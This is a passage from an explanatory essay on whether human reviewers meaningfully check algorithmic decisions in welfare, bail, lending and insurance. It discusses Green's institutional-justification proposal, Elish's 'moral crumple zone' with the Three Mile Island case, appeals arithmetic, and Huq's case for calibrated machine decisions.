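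Green wants to move the main check from the human reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with a reviewer. If it passes, the agency would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval.

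A job centre that wanted to sort unemployed people by computer might have to run a trial in which some of the profiles were known to be wrong. If clerks changed hardly any of the wrong profiles, the centre couldn't promise that clerks would protect people from the software's mistakes. It could then improve the software, give the clerks more time or abandon the plan. Such a trial seems clearly better than asking whether clerks are allowed to change a profile.

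The proposal has drawbacks, however. The decisions people make without an algorithm rarely face such a test, and they can be bad too. If the bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better than most of the judges, a long delay in using it would have meant more missed court dates and arrests, or more people jailed unnecessarily. An agency should therefore compare the new arrangement with the present one, not with an ideal.

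Evidence from before the launch may also mislead, because reviewers' behaviour can change over time, as it did among Kentucky's judges. Green's first stage would work better if the agency had to repeat the tests. Public approval is a weaker safeguard for people the public dislikes, such as defendants or benefit claimants suspected of fraud, and a popular tool could easily be approved even if it treats them badly.

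### The nearest person gets the blame

An ineffective reviewer can still be useful to an organisation when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a reviewer a *moral crumple zone* because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, despite having had little control over it. The crumple zone of a car similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

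One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators thought a relief valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. But the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The valve was stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Many early accounts blamed operator error, and the operators did misjudge the situation, but the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

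A loan officer who approves a discriminatory refusal could end up in a similar position. She signed the refusal and had the authority to change it, and the bank can point to her training certificate. But the bank's managers chose the software and gave her 90 seconds to decide. Gaube and colleagues describe such arrangements as giving people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. The subpostmasters' case was even more extreme, because they had to answer for Horizon's figures without the authority to reject them.

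Elish's argument means that investigators should find out what an operator could have seen and done before they decide how much to blame her. The records used to measure effective control would help, because they show what was on her screen and how many cases she had that day. Operators can still be at fault. A doctor who has the file, the time and a clear warning, and still approves a dangerous dose, deserves some of the blame.

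Legal duties can make the problem better or worse. If a law requires only that a named person approve each decision, the blame falls on that person. The AI Act spreads the duties more widely by requiring makers to design systems for oversight and the organisations that use them to provide competent, supported staff. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers from dismissal, which helps when an employer might punish them for rightly disagreeing with a recommendation.

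### What a person can still offer

None of this rules out a right to a human decision. Green doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone. He cites the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context. For example, a rule may say that claimants who miss two appointments lose their benefits. Someone has to decide whether it should apply to a man who was at his daughter's funeral, and the people who wrote the rule may not have considered such a case.

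A reviewer can help partly by learning facts that the system lacks. For example, a man may have missed an appointment for a reason that the form has no box for. A reviewer who sees only the form can't learn that reason, but she can if she talks to him. The right to give one's side is therefore more useful than a second review of the same information.

Appeals bring in such facts and also concentrate effort on fewer cases. Imagine an office that makes 10,000 computer-aided decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Checking each one for 90 seconds would take 250 hours and, at the 40 per cent catch rate used earlier, would find 200 errors. If 300 people appeal, and 200 of them were given wrong decisions, an official could spend half an hour on each appeal, with time to listen to the person, and finish in 150 hours. If she gets every appeal right, she also corrects 200 errors.

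The other 300 errors would remain. If only 0.2 per cent of people appeal, as the plaintiffs allege about UnitedHealth's policyholders, the office would hear 20 cases and correct at most 20 errors. A right of appeal therefore can't replace checks on the decisions that nobody contests. It is also little help to someone who never learns that a computer was involved or why the decision went against her. That is why the right to an explanation matters in SCHUFA and the Dun & Bradstreet case.

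Dignity is a separate argument. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Someone about to lose her home may want to explain herself to a person who can understand what losing it means, even if that person decides no more accurately than the software. Counting errors doesn't measure this benefit. An official who signs without listening doesn't provide it, and pretending that the official considered the case may be more insulting than admitting that a computer decided it.

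The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision, because people can be biased and inconsistent too. He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often protect people better. His argument is persuasive when the question is whether someone will repay a loan, since a good model may well predict this better than a loan officer. It is less persuasive for the man at the funeral, because no forecast can settle whether he had a good excuse.

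An organisation should test a review according to its purpose. If the reviewer is there to catch wrong predictions, the organisation should measure how many she catches and how many correct ones she overturns. If she is there to hear appeals, it should check whether people can reach her, whether she considers what they tell her, and whether a good reason changes the result. A bank may need both kinds of review, but one overworked loan officer probably can't do both in 90 seconds.
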